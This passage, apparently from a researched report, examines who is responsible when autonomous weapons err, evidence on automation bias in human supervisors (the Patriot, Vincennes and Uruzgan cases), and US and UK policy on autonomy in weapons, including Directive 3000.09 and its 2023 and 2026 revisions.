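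Blount asked whether a programmer would be guilty of a war crime if a coding fault led to an illegal act, but he gave no answer. Under ordinary legal principles, a programmer who made an honest mistake would not be guilty, because he would not have intended the attack.

### Answering for the decision to send it

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, thought critics had exaggerated the difficulty of assigning blame. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he argued that people remain responsible for how they program a weapon and where they use it, even if none of them controls a particular attack. On this view, a commander must answer for the risk of sending out a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain.

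A rough calculation supports him. Suppose tests show that one in 50 lorries the software selects is civilian, and the aircraft will attack 100 lorries in a campaign. The commander cannot predict which attacks will be mistakes, but he should expect about two. He therefore cannot say that the deaths were unforeseeable, and a court or his superiors can ask whether he was right to risk them.

However, the calculation is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If the software is wrong one time in 50 on a test range but one time in five among farmers carrying pipes, the commander may have relied in good faith on a bad figure. Blame would then fall on whoever produced the figure, or on whoever allowed the aircraft to be used in conditions unlike those of the tests.

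Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors, thought critics relied too heavily on individual guilt. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they argued that it would be a mistake to give up machines that reduced harm to civilians just so that someone could always be held accountable. States already bear responsibility for how their forces fight, and they can set standards for designing and testing weapons. A good standard might prevent the attack on the farmers, which a trial could only punish afterward.

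State responsibility has a mixed record, though. None of the crew of the USS Vincennes faced a court martial for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting liability. The families waited almost eight years and got the money because their government pursued the case. The farmers' government might not want to pursue one if it were an ally of the country that sent the aircraft.

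### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* is typical of how commentators described the incident, and the Washington Post's 2011 report on drones called the gun semi-autonomous. The facts do not support the view that a robot chose to target the soldiers.

Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood 20 metres apart in a row, firing at ground targets. The guns had a computerised mode, but all eight were set to manual that day, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it. When it started again, it swung completely to the left and fired 15 to 20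 shots along the row in under a second. Fifteen other soldiers were injured.

ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported early on that the defence force was investigating a possible software fault. The military board of inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, as Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor operation. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not reported this to South Africa or explained what maintenance the part needed.

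The board's instructions included establishing any criminal or civil liability, according to Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007). The board and the police both ruled out human negligence, but Engelbrecht, in *Software acquitted* (2008), quoted Richard Young, a defence technology executive who was sure someone had been negligent. Young said the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops, which would have kept it from swinging too far, were not in place. The soldiers' union had already complained about the guns' age and maintenance. In Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), the union claimed that the police findings implied the defence department was legally liable, and demanded compensation.

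The published accounts do not record any punishment or any payment by the manufacturer. In January 2008 Lekota had not decided whether to act against the company, and the police had passed their file to prosecutors, who were expected to order an inquest. Each bereaved family received 6,000 rand, then a little under $900, for funeral and other expenses, according to a parliamentary answer published by People's Assembly. The money did not come from public funds. Lekota had promised to publish the investigation's results, but according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition member of parliament was still asking Lekota's successor for the report and for the name of whoever was responsible.

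This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because under the older rule he describes, a manufacturer answers for a pin that breaks just as it does for a candle that explodes. The obstacles to assigning responsibility were more ordinary. Several groups of people might have prevented the accident, and the government was investigating its own army and did not release the full report. An inquiry into an autonomous aircraft would face the same obstacles, and its technical work would probably be harder, since an engineer can at least see that a pin has sheared.

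### Where the gap is real

Criminal law covers deliberate misuse of a machine. A commander who orders an aircraft to bomb surrendering soldiers has the necessary intent, and so does a programmer who secretly writes such an instruction. If everyone took reasonable care and the aircraft killed the farmers by mistake, probably nobody committed a crime, but the same is true of an honest mistake by a human crew. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none with a crime, because it concluded they had not intended to hit a hospital.

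The gap in criminal responsibility is real in Sparrow's own example, where a machine does on purpose what would be a war crime if a person did it, because no human intended the act. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule applies only if the subordinate is capable of committing a crime. This gap is narrow, and it arises only with a kind of machine that did not exist in 2011. A more likely problem is a reckless commander who sends an aircraft into a village knowing that it often errs. International courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and states could settle the matter by changing the definition.

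In principle, civil responsibility has no gap, because a state can compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. In practice, the farmers' families would probably struggle to win compensation. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime, and in 1988 the Supreme Court protected contractors from many claims over designs that the government had approved. The families would face the same obstacles if a Reaper crew in Nevada had fired the missile, so autonomy did not create this gap. A legislature could close it by making the government pay for every civilian killed by mistake.

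Most of the moral gap disappears if the commander can be blamed for where he sent the aircraft, and the testers for a careless estimate of its errors. If they all took proper care, the farmers' deaths were an accident, and Sparrow accepted that some deaths in war will be accidents. But he also thought relatives were entitled to know the reason for a death, which is harder to provide when the aircraft is autonomous. Investigators can ask a pilot what he thought he saw. The commander of the autonomous aircraft can explain why he sent it to the valley, but he has only the log to explain why it attacked that lorry, and the log might show only that the software identified the pipes as rockets with 97 per cent confidence.

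## Does a person watching the machine control it?

Officials answered many worries about autonomy by promising that a person would stay "on the loop", watching the aircraft and able to stop it. The British rule on responsibility depends on such a supervisor, and only such a supervisor could have spotted the irrigation pipes before the aircraft fired on the farmers' lorry. But a supervisor prevents a mistaken attack only if he notices the mistake, trusts his own judgement over the software's, and acts in time. Long before 2011, psychologists had studied how often people manage this, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, with discouraging results.

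The U.S. Department of Defense had warned that people could stop paying attention to "vital oversight", and the UK Ministry of Defence accepted in paragraph 506 of its doctrine note that a monitoring pilot "will be less aware" of what the aircraft is doing. The ministry treated this as a trade-off between the pilot's workload and his control. It wanted legal reviewers to find out exactly what each ground station showed the pilot, because he depends on the aircraft's sensors to see its surroundings.

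### Accepting the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, looked for it in a task based on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was developing so that operators could redirect it in flight. They asked 64 students to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target, using a printed table that showed which missiles could reach the target and how long remained to redirect each one. In one of the two trials, the table also had symbols ranking the computer's preferred choices. For half the students, that trial included intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

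The students decided faster with the computer's advice, and they were no slower when it was wrong. The advice made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but students made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.4 per cent of the time). This is suggestive, though the extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder. Because of this result, the researchers left the ranking out of their next prototype. The computer would still eliminate missiles that could not do the job, but a person would choose among the rest without advice.

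*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, provides a better comparison. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge or the map needed a response. Across 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

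| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid failed to report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were. Telling a drone crew that its software makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from following it when it is wrong.

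The best argument for the aid is in the bottom row of the table, which shows that students who had it did better overall. That improvement justifies using the aid if all errors are equally serious, as they were in the simulator, but it may not for a weapon, because overlooking an enemy lorry and destroying a farmer's lorry are very different errors.

Professional crews have more training than students and more reason to be careful, but they can still make the same kinds of mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised aircraft in scenarios with similar traps. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. An operator may therefore honestly give an inquiry a false account of what he saw.

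### Boredom, delay and the time to object

People are also poor at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their performance fell noticeably after the first half hour. A crew monitoring a well-automated aircraft might watch for days before the software made a dangerous mistake.

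Even an attentive supervisor may not understand what he is looking at. A pilot who turns an aircraft by hand knows why it is turning, but a supervisor has to work out the reason afterwards. Suppose the software is tracking a lorry that it detected carrying rockets. The lorry passes behind a wood while the supervisor is busy with another aircraft, and the software starts tracking a different lorry on the far side. When he looks back, he sees a lorry marked as a target, just as before.

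Satellite links delay both the picture the crew sees and the commands it sends. A signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km high, and back to the ground, so the two trips take at least half a second. Processing the video and passing it through other equipment add further delay. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted developers to measure these delays, which matter most when the crew has little time to stop an attack.

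Suppose the software gives 30 seconds' notice before it attacks a lorry. The warning takes one second to reach the supervisor, who needs five seconds to turn from another aircraft. He then takes 20 seconds to examine the picture and decide whether the lorry is carrying pipes or rockets, which is not long for that decision. His veto takes another second to arrive and stops the attack with three seconds to spare. If he had first spent ten seconds finishing what he was doing, the veto would have arrived seven seconds too late.

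### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the trouble to the system's origins. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it in 1991 against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people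 to manage each step.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and received no reply from the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

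US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's IFF transponder. Its inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The RAF's board of inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, but it found many other contributory causes, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because programmers had based it on missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF query. Training had taught the crew to "react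 quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On this account, people decided to fire, but they had little besides Patriot's own data on which to base a refusal, and the Army had trained them to trust that data.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Hawley, the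 officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He blamed the Army for trusting the system naively and for not preparing crews to supervise it.

The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed the poor performance of the IFF system, the failure of air defence systems to share information, and Patriot's "largely automatic" operation. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine attacking ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

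Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. As a share of all 41,000 flights, those two losses are about one in 20,000. An operator who knew only the second figure would have had far too much confidence in an alarm.

Automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had successfully engaged at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all nine, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training, but it did not recommend abandoning automation.

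### The Vincennes

In the Patriot cases people failed to correct the machine's errors, whereas the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread instruments that were right. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. He decided to fire less than four minutes after the first report of an F-14.

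Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data had probably misled the crew. An operator had picked up a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to interrogate the area around the airport. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry and added that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly near a battle. He also called for work on the displays because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude.

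The case supports Arkin's point about people under stress, but it is weaker evidence for letting the machine decide. Aegis tracked the aircraft's altitude correctly but had not identified it as an airliner. An automatic system with a rule to attack any unidentified aircraft that did not respond to warnings might also have fired.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside later attacks on airliners. In one, an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

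### The convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, two American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The US military's inquiry concluded that the attack had killed as many as 23 of them. A Predator crew in Nevada had watched the vehicles for more than three hours, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. The crew had come to believe that the vehicles were carrying insurgents who meant to attack an American special forces team on the ground several miles away, and the ground commander approved the strike.

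Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The crew questioned this, and the description soon changed to adolescents. By the time of the strike, the ground commander believed all the passengers were men of military age. A transcript published by the Los Angeles Times in 2011 shows that the crew took the men's stopping to pray as a sign that they were Taliban.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse what they received and pass it on. The American commander in Afghanistan reprimanded six officers.

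People, not software, chose this target. They flew the aircraft, interpreted the video, approved the attack and fired the missiles, so they were fully "in the loop". Anyone who proposes an autonomous aircraft can fairly compare it with crews like this one rather than with an ideal crew whose expectations never affect what it sees. But investigators could at least read what this crew had said to one another and trace how the error grew.

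The case also shows that adding observers does not necessarily add independent checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick similarly found that two-person crews using automated aids were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction, and as likely to miss a problem that the aid had not reported.

### Better displays, training and limits

Better displays are the most obvious remedy. On the Vincennes, a screen that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have given the crew one of the crucial facts they needed. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment on computer advice for pilots dealing with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who received the advice did better than unaided pilots when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The experimenters therefore preferred displays that show the aircraft's condition to those that recommend actions, unless the advice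 is perfectly reliable. For a drone, this would mean showing the supervisor the lorry's load and recent movements before the software's assessment of it.

No display will solve the whole problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and found that each had its own risks. It also found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

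Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. This suggests that training could help a supervisor veto bad attacks, but may not help him notice a child whom the software has not detected.

Making operators feel responsible may help, but it is hard to do this by instruction. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

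The U.S. Department of Defense favoured sliding autonomy, which adjusts to the crew's workload. It would let a crew hand over the flying during a crisis and concentrate on the target. But if the software takes over more decisions whenever the crew is busy, it may take over the decision to fire when that decision most needs attention. The crew also has to know which decisions the software has taken over. The F/A-18 was lost because an officer gave an order that was lethal in the mode then in use, though it would have been harmless in another.

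Limits on where and when a machine may attack are more promising, because the supervisor then has less to watch for. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A similar limit could help over land. Suppose a crew checks that no civilian vehicles are within 10 km of a group of rocket launchers, then lets an aircraft attack vehicles beside the launchers. A lorry travelling at 40 km/h would need 15 minutes to arrive from outside the checked area. The crew therefore has good reason to believe that no civilian lorry will arrive if the permission expires after ten minutes, but the check is almost worthless if the permission lasts two days.

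Such limits work best in deserts and at sea, because in a town a civilian can walk out of a house a few seconds after the check.

### More recent evidence

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, and could change their answers after advice from a computer or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more.

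This supports teaching crews how their software works in some depth, since a short introduction may leave them overconfident. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained crew would accept a wrong target.

The reports about Lavender, the Israeli system said to have marked suspected militants in Gaza, come from an actual war but are harder to verify. One of +972's anonymous sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the source was right, a person approved every strike, but that kind of check could not have distinguished a militant from a man the software had marked by mistake.

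### When supervision amounts to control

A supervisor controls an attack if he would probably stop it when it was wrong. A stop button is necessary for this, but the experiments and the inquiries suggest several further conditions:

1. He has evidence that does not come from the software he is checking, and enough of it to recognise a mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little.
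2. He has time to examine that evidence after allowing for the link and for his other work. If he runs out of time or loses contact, the weapon holds fire.
3. He supervises few enough aircraft to follow what each one is doing. The fan-out estimate is a poor guide here, because it measures whether the aircraft stay useful and not whether a person would catch a wrongful attack.
4. He knows what the machine will do next, and what it will do in response to his own orders.
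5. He expects some alarms to be false, and his superiors will not punish him for a reasonable refusal to fire.

Armed forces could test this by planting mistakes in exercises without warning the supervisor, and counting how many he stops. The students in Skitka's experiment rejected about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions they received. If two in every 100 lorries the software selected were civilian, a supervisor who did no better than the students would reduce the number of wrongful attacks from two to 1.3.

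A trained crew with a good display and plenty of time would probably do much better, but it would need to spend much of that time studying each target. One person could then supervise only a few aircraft near possible targets, perhaps only one, so autonomy there would reduce staffing much less than planners hoped.

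## What limits did the American and British governments set?

By the end of 2013, neither the American nor the British government had banned weapons that would decide to kill. The US Department of Defense required senior officials to approve most such weapons, and British ministers said they had no plans to build any.

The two governments' statements appeared in documents with very different authority. A plan describes what a service hopes or expects to build, and doctrine advises armed forces on how to think about their work. A directive binds a department's staff until someone changes it. People on both sides of the dispute often quoted all three as if they were settled government policy.

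### The Air Force's condition

In its 2009 Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected artificial intelligence to let aircraft make combat decisions and act on them without necessarily waiting for a person. Before aircraft could use this ability to kill, political and military leaders would have to decide whether machines should have it at all, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would be responsible for mistakes. The Air Force wanted these discussions to happen soon so that the answers would guide the technology. It mentioned nuclear strikes as a case where it thought the technology might be ready before the safeguards were.

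If leaders agreed to allow autonomy, commanders would set its level for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people. A commander might let an aircraft choose its route to a valley but require a person's approval before it fired there. People would monitor the aircraft and could override it instantly.

That last assurance is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's forecast that machines would eventually make decisions in millionths of a second. A person needs perhaps a second to press a button, in which time such a machine could make a million decisions.

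The condition was also weaker than a prohibition. The Air Force scheduled automatic attacks for some time between 2025 and 2047, "assuming legal and policy decisions allow".

### A promise for the foreseeable future

The U.S. Department of Defense was firmer in its 2011 roadmap, which covered all the services. It said that, for the foreseeable future, people would keep control over decisions to use force from unmanned systems and over the choice of individual targets. This ruled out a commander deciding to attack and letting the machine choose the targets.

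But "the foreseeable future" has no end date, and the roadmap was a vision to guide investment. It also contained a fictional scene in which a commander launches an unmanned fighter, the MQ-1000, under rules of engagement that allow it to operate autonomously. The fighter immediately shoots down an enemy unmanned aircraft without a person choosing the moment. Nobody was aboard the target, and the Department warned that such scenes were not requirements. Still, the roadmap covered the next 25 years, so the scene is consistent with the promise only if "the foreseeable future" ends within that period.

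### Directive 3000.09

The first binding rules came on 21 November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It applied to the whole department, from the laboratories that design weapons to the commanders who use them. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive appeared two days after Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on such weapons in *Losing Humanity*, too soon to have been written in reply.

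The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the judgement might consist of switching the gun on when an attack is likely. If an aircraft hunted lorries in a valley for two days, officials would have to decide whether the commander's original order involved enough judgement.

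There is good reason for a flexible standard, since nobody can supervise the interception of a mortar round as closely as an attack on a lorry. But the department has not defined its standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell when the department has broken it.

The more concrete rules require a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see what state the weapon is in, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion over modes that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003. When engineers later change the software, they must retest it to make sure they have not weakened a safety feature.

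#### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive exempts three groups of weapons from special review and sends them through ordinary procurement:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets.
3. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as radar jammers.

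Anything else needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before it enters service. The table applies these rules, and those of the 2023 revision, to invented weapons.

| Invented weapon | Under the 2012 rules | Under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose crew selects every lorry it attacks | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
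| Drone that finds and jams radars by itself | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against missiles | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| The same gun, set to pick out swimmers near the ship | Senior review | Senior review |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed ship against missiles | Senior review | Ordinary approval |
| Drone that finds and attacks lorries by itself | Senior review | Senior review |

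The directive's exemption for defensive weapons does not let a machine select a person as its target, but the machine may still kill people because an aircraft with a pilot inside counts as equipment. Patriot, which had already killed a friendly pilot, appears to fit the exemption when in automatic mode. It would therefore not need senior review, although the general rules on testing and controls would still apply.

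The boundary of the semi-autonomous group is also somewhat unclear. The directive's glossary counts homing missiles that find their targets after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the intended targets will be in the area the missile searches. If a crew sees three enemy tanks alone in a desert and fires a missile that will select one of them when it arrives, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew fired the same missile at a road where tanks might be passing, the missile would arguably be autonomous, because it would be finding targets that the crew had never seen.

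If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft loses contact with its crew, the directive forbids it to select and attack a new target but allows it to attack one that an authorised person had already selected. This rule removes the military advantage that planners hoped to gain from autonomy under jamming, unless the department puts the weapon through senior review as an autonomous one.

#### What the reviewers check

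Before development, the three officials have to confirm that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgement and limits the consequences of failure. They also need a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they have to confirm that the tests covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that operators have adequate training. Lawyers must also complete their review.

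The deputy secretary can waive these requirements, except for the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon at such times, so a waiver could weaken the protection when it is most needed.

#### Not a ban

The directive does not make a weapon illegal simply because it selects its own targets. Mark Gubrud, a physicist writing for ICRAC, thought in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of calls for a ban. In his view, it rested on a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons under certain guidelines. Human Rights Watch viewed the directive more favorably, as in effect a moratorium, though one that officials could lift.

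Both readings are defensible because the reviewers could approve every proposal or none without breaking the directive. The procedure may also discourage autonomous weapons even if reviewers never reject one, since a programme manager can avoid two rounds of senior review by keeping a person in charge of selecting targets.

The department had to renew, cancel or reissue Carter's text within five years, or it would expire in November 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was first amended in May 2017.

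### The 2023 revision

A new version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. It had grown from 15 pages to 24 and included a flowchart to help officials through the review. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). He said one aim was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) saw it as permission to proceed with such weapons.

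The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) tightened some rules. A weapon must now stay within the area its commander intended, as well as the time. This is useful because a check for civilians is valid only for a particular place and period. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, targets or surroundings, so an aircraft approved for hunting tanks in a desert would need one before hunting lorries in a town. The department also added its ethical principles for artificial intelligence, including one that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

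Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised weapons defending unmanned vehicles and ships no longer need senior review if they attack only equipment. The exemption for defending bases now covers weapons located elsewhere and connected by a network. The first change is easier to justify by efficiency than by necessity, because the usual argument for automatic defence is that it saves the people being defended, and an unmanned ship may have nobody aboard.

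Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the department had still not explained "appropriate levels". It also pointed out that the directive allowed sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons.

Outsiders could not easily judge how strict the reviews were. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department disclosed little when reporters asked about them. Some secrecy about weapons is inevitable, but if the department published the number of approvals and refusals, outsiders could judge much better whether the process was a real limit, and an enemy would learn little.

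### Pressure to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 2023 text was still under discussion in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating its definitions rather than replacing them.

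Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks that rapidly revising the directive would pose to American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego was worried about autonomous weapons and defended the directive, though critics of the original version had wanted something stronger.

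The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company that had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". The company wanted a stricter limit on weapons than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

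The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, described a new chapter on future systems in which artificial intelligence starts an action and a person monitors it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' progress might require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine called for clear ethical guidelines but did not supply any. The Air Force had made a similar forecast in 2009, also without supplying such guidelines.

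A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's artificial intelligence does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement describes current practice, so it does not contradict the new chapter's description of a possible future. It also does not commit the department to keeping a person in the loop later.

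According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill under discussion in Congress in 2026 would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also refers to human judgement but does not specify what that involves. The department can rewrite its own directive, but a law would remain in force after a change of defence secretary.

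### The British note and its reception

Britain had no comparable directive in 2011, but it had Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, whose definition of autonomy became well known. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre can issue a provisional note of this kind before the armed forces have settled their views on a subject. Such a note can inform later doctrine, but it does not have the authority of government policy. In Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, the ministry stated that no higher-level policy on unmanned aircraft existed. The ministry's only long-term plan for developing them dated from 2005 and had not been updated.

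In the note, the ministry said it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain, a statement that later looked like a national commitment. It added that it wanted more automation where this would make systems more effective.

Almost every part of the sentence leaves the ministry some latitude. "Currently" sets no time limit, and stating no intention to develop such systems does not prohibit developing them. The sentence also does not mention buying them. The command chain includes the officer who orders a flight, so a lawyer could argue that this order counts as human intervention even if nobody approves the attack itself. The natural reading is stricter, but the wording does not require it.

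The UK Ministry of Defence knew its position was incomplete. It wanted Britain to establish quickly what machine behaviour would be acceptable, and asked whether the country was already moving involuntarily towards a "Terminator-like reality". It also worried that unmanned aircraft might make war more likely by removing the risk to the side using them. It suggested that the scale of American attacks in Pakistan and Yemen depended on unmanned aircraft, since the United States had capable manned aircraft but was not using them there.

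These passages attracted more attention than the assurance. The Guardian reported on the note in April 2011 under a headline that mentioned "The Terminators", and emphasised the warning that armed robots could make war more likely. That warning applied mainly to aircraft that people were already flying by remote control, because a government can send a Reaper without risking a pilot, whether or not the aircraft makes any decisions.

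The UK Ministry of Defence removed the note from its website and later put it back, which was awkward because it had published the note to encourage debate. In the note, the ministry also suggested that staff might say "remotely piloted aircraft" when talking to the media, because "unmanned" could make an uninformed audience worry about how much control people had. "Remotely piloted" accurately described a Reaper, but it would have been misleading for a highly automated aircraft like Watchkeeper.

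### What ministers promised in 2013

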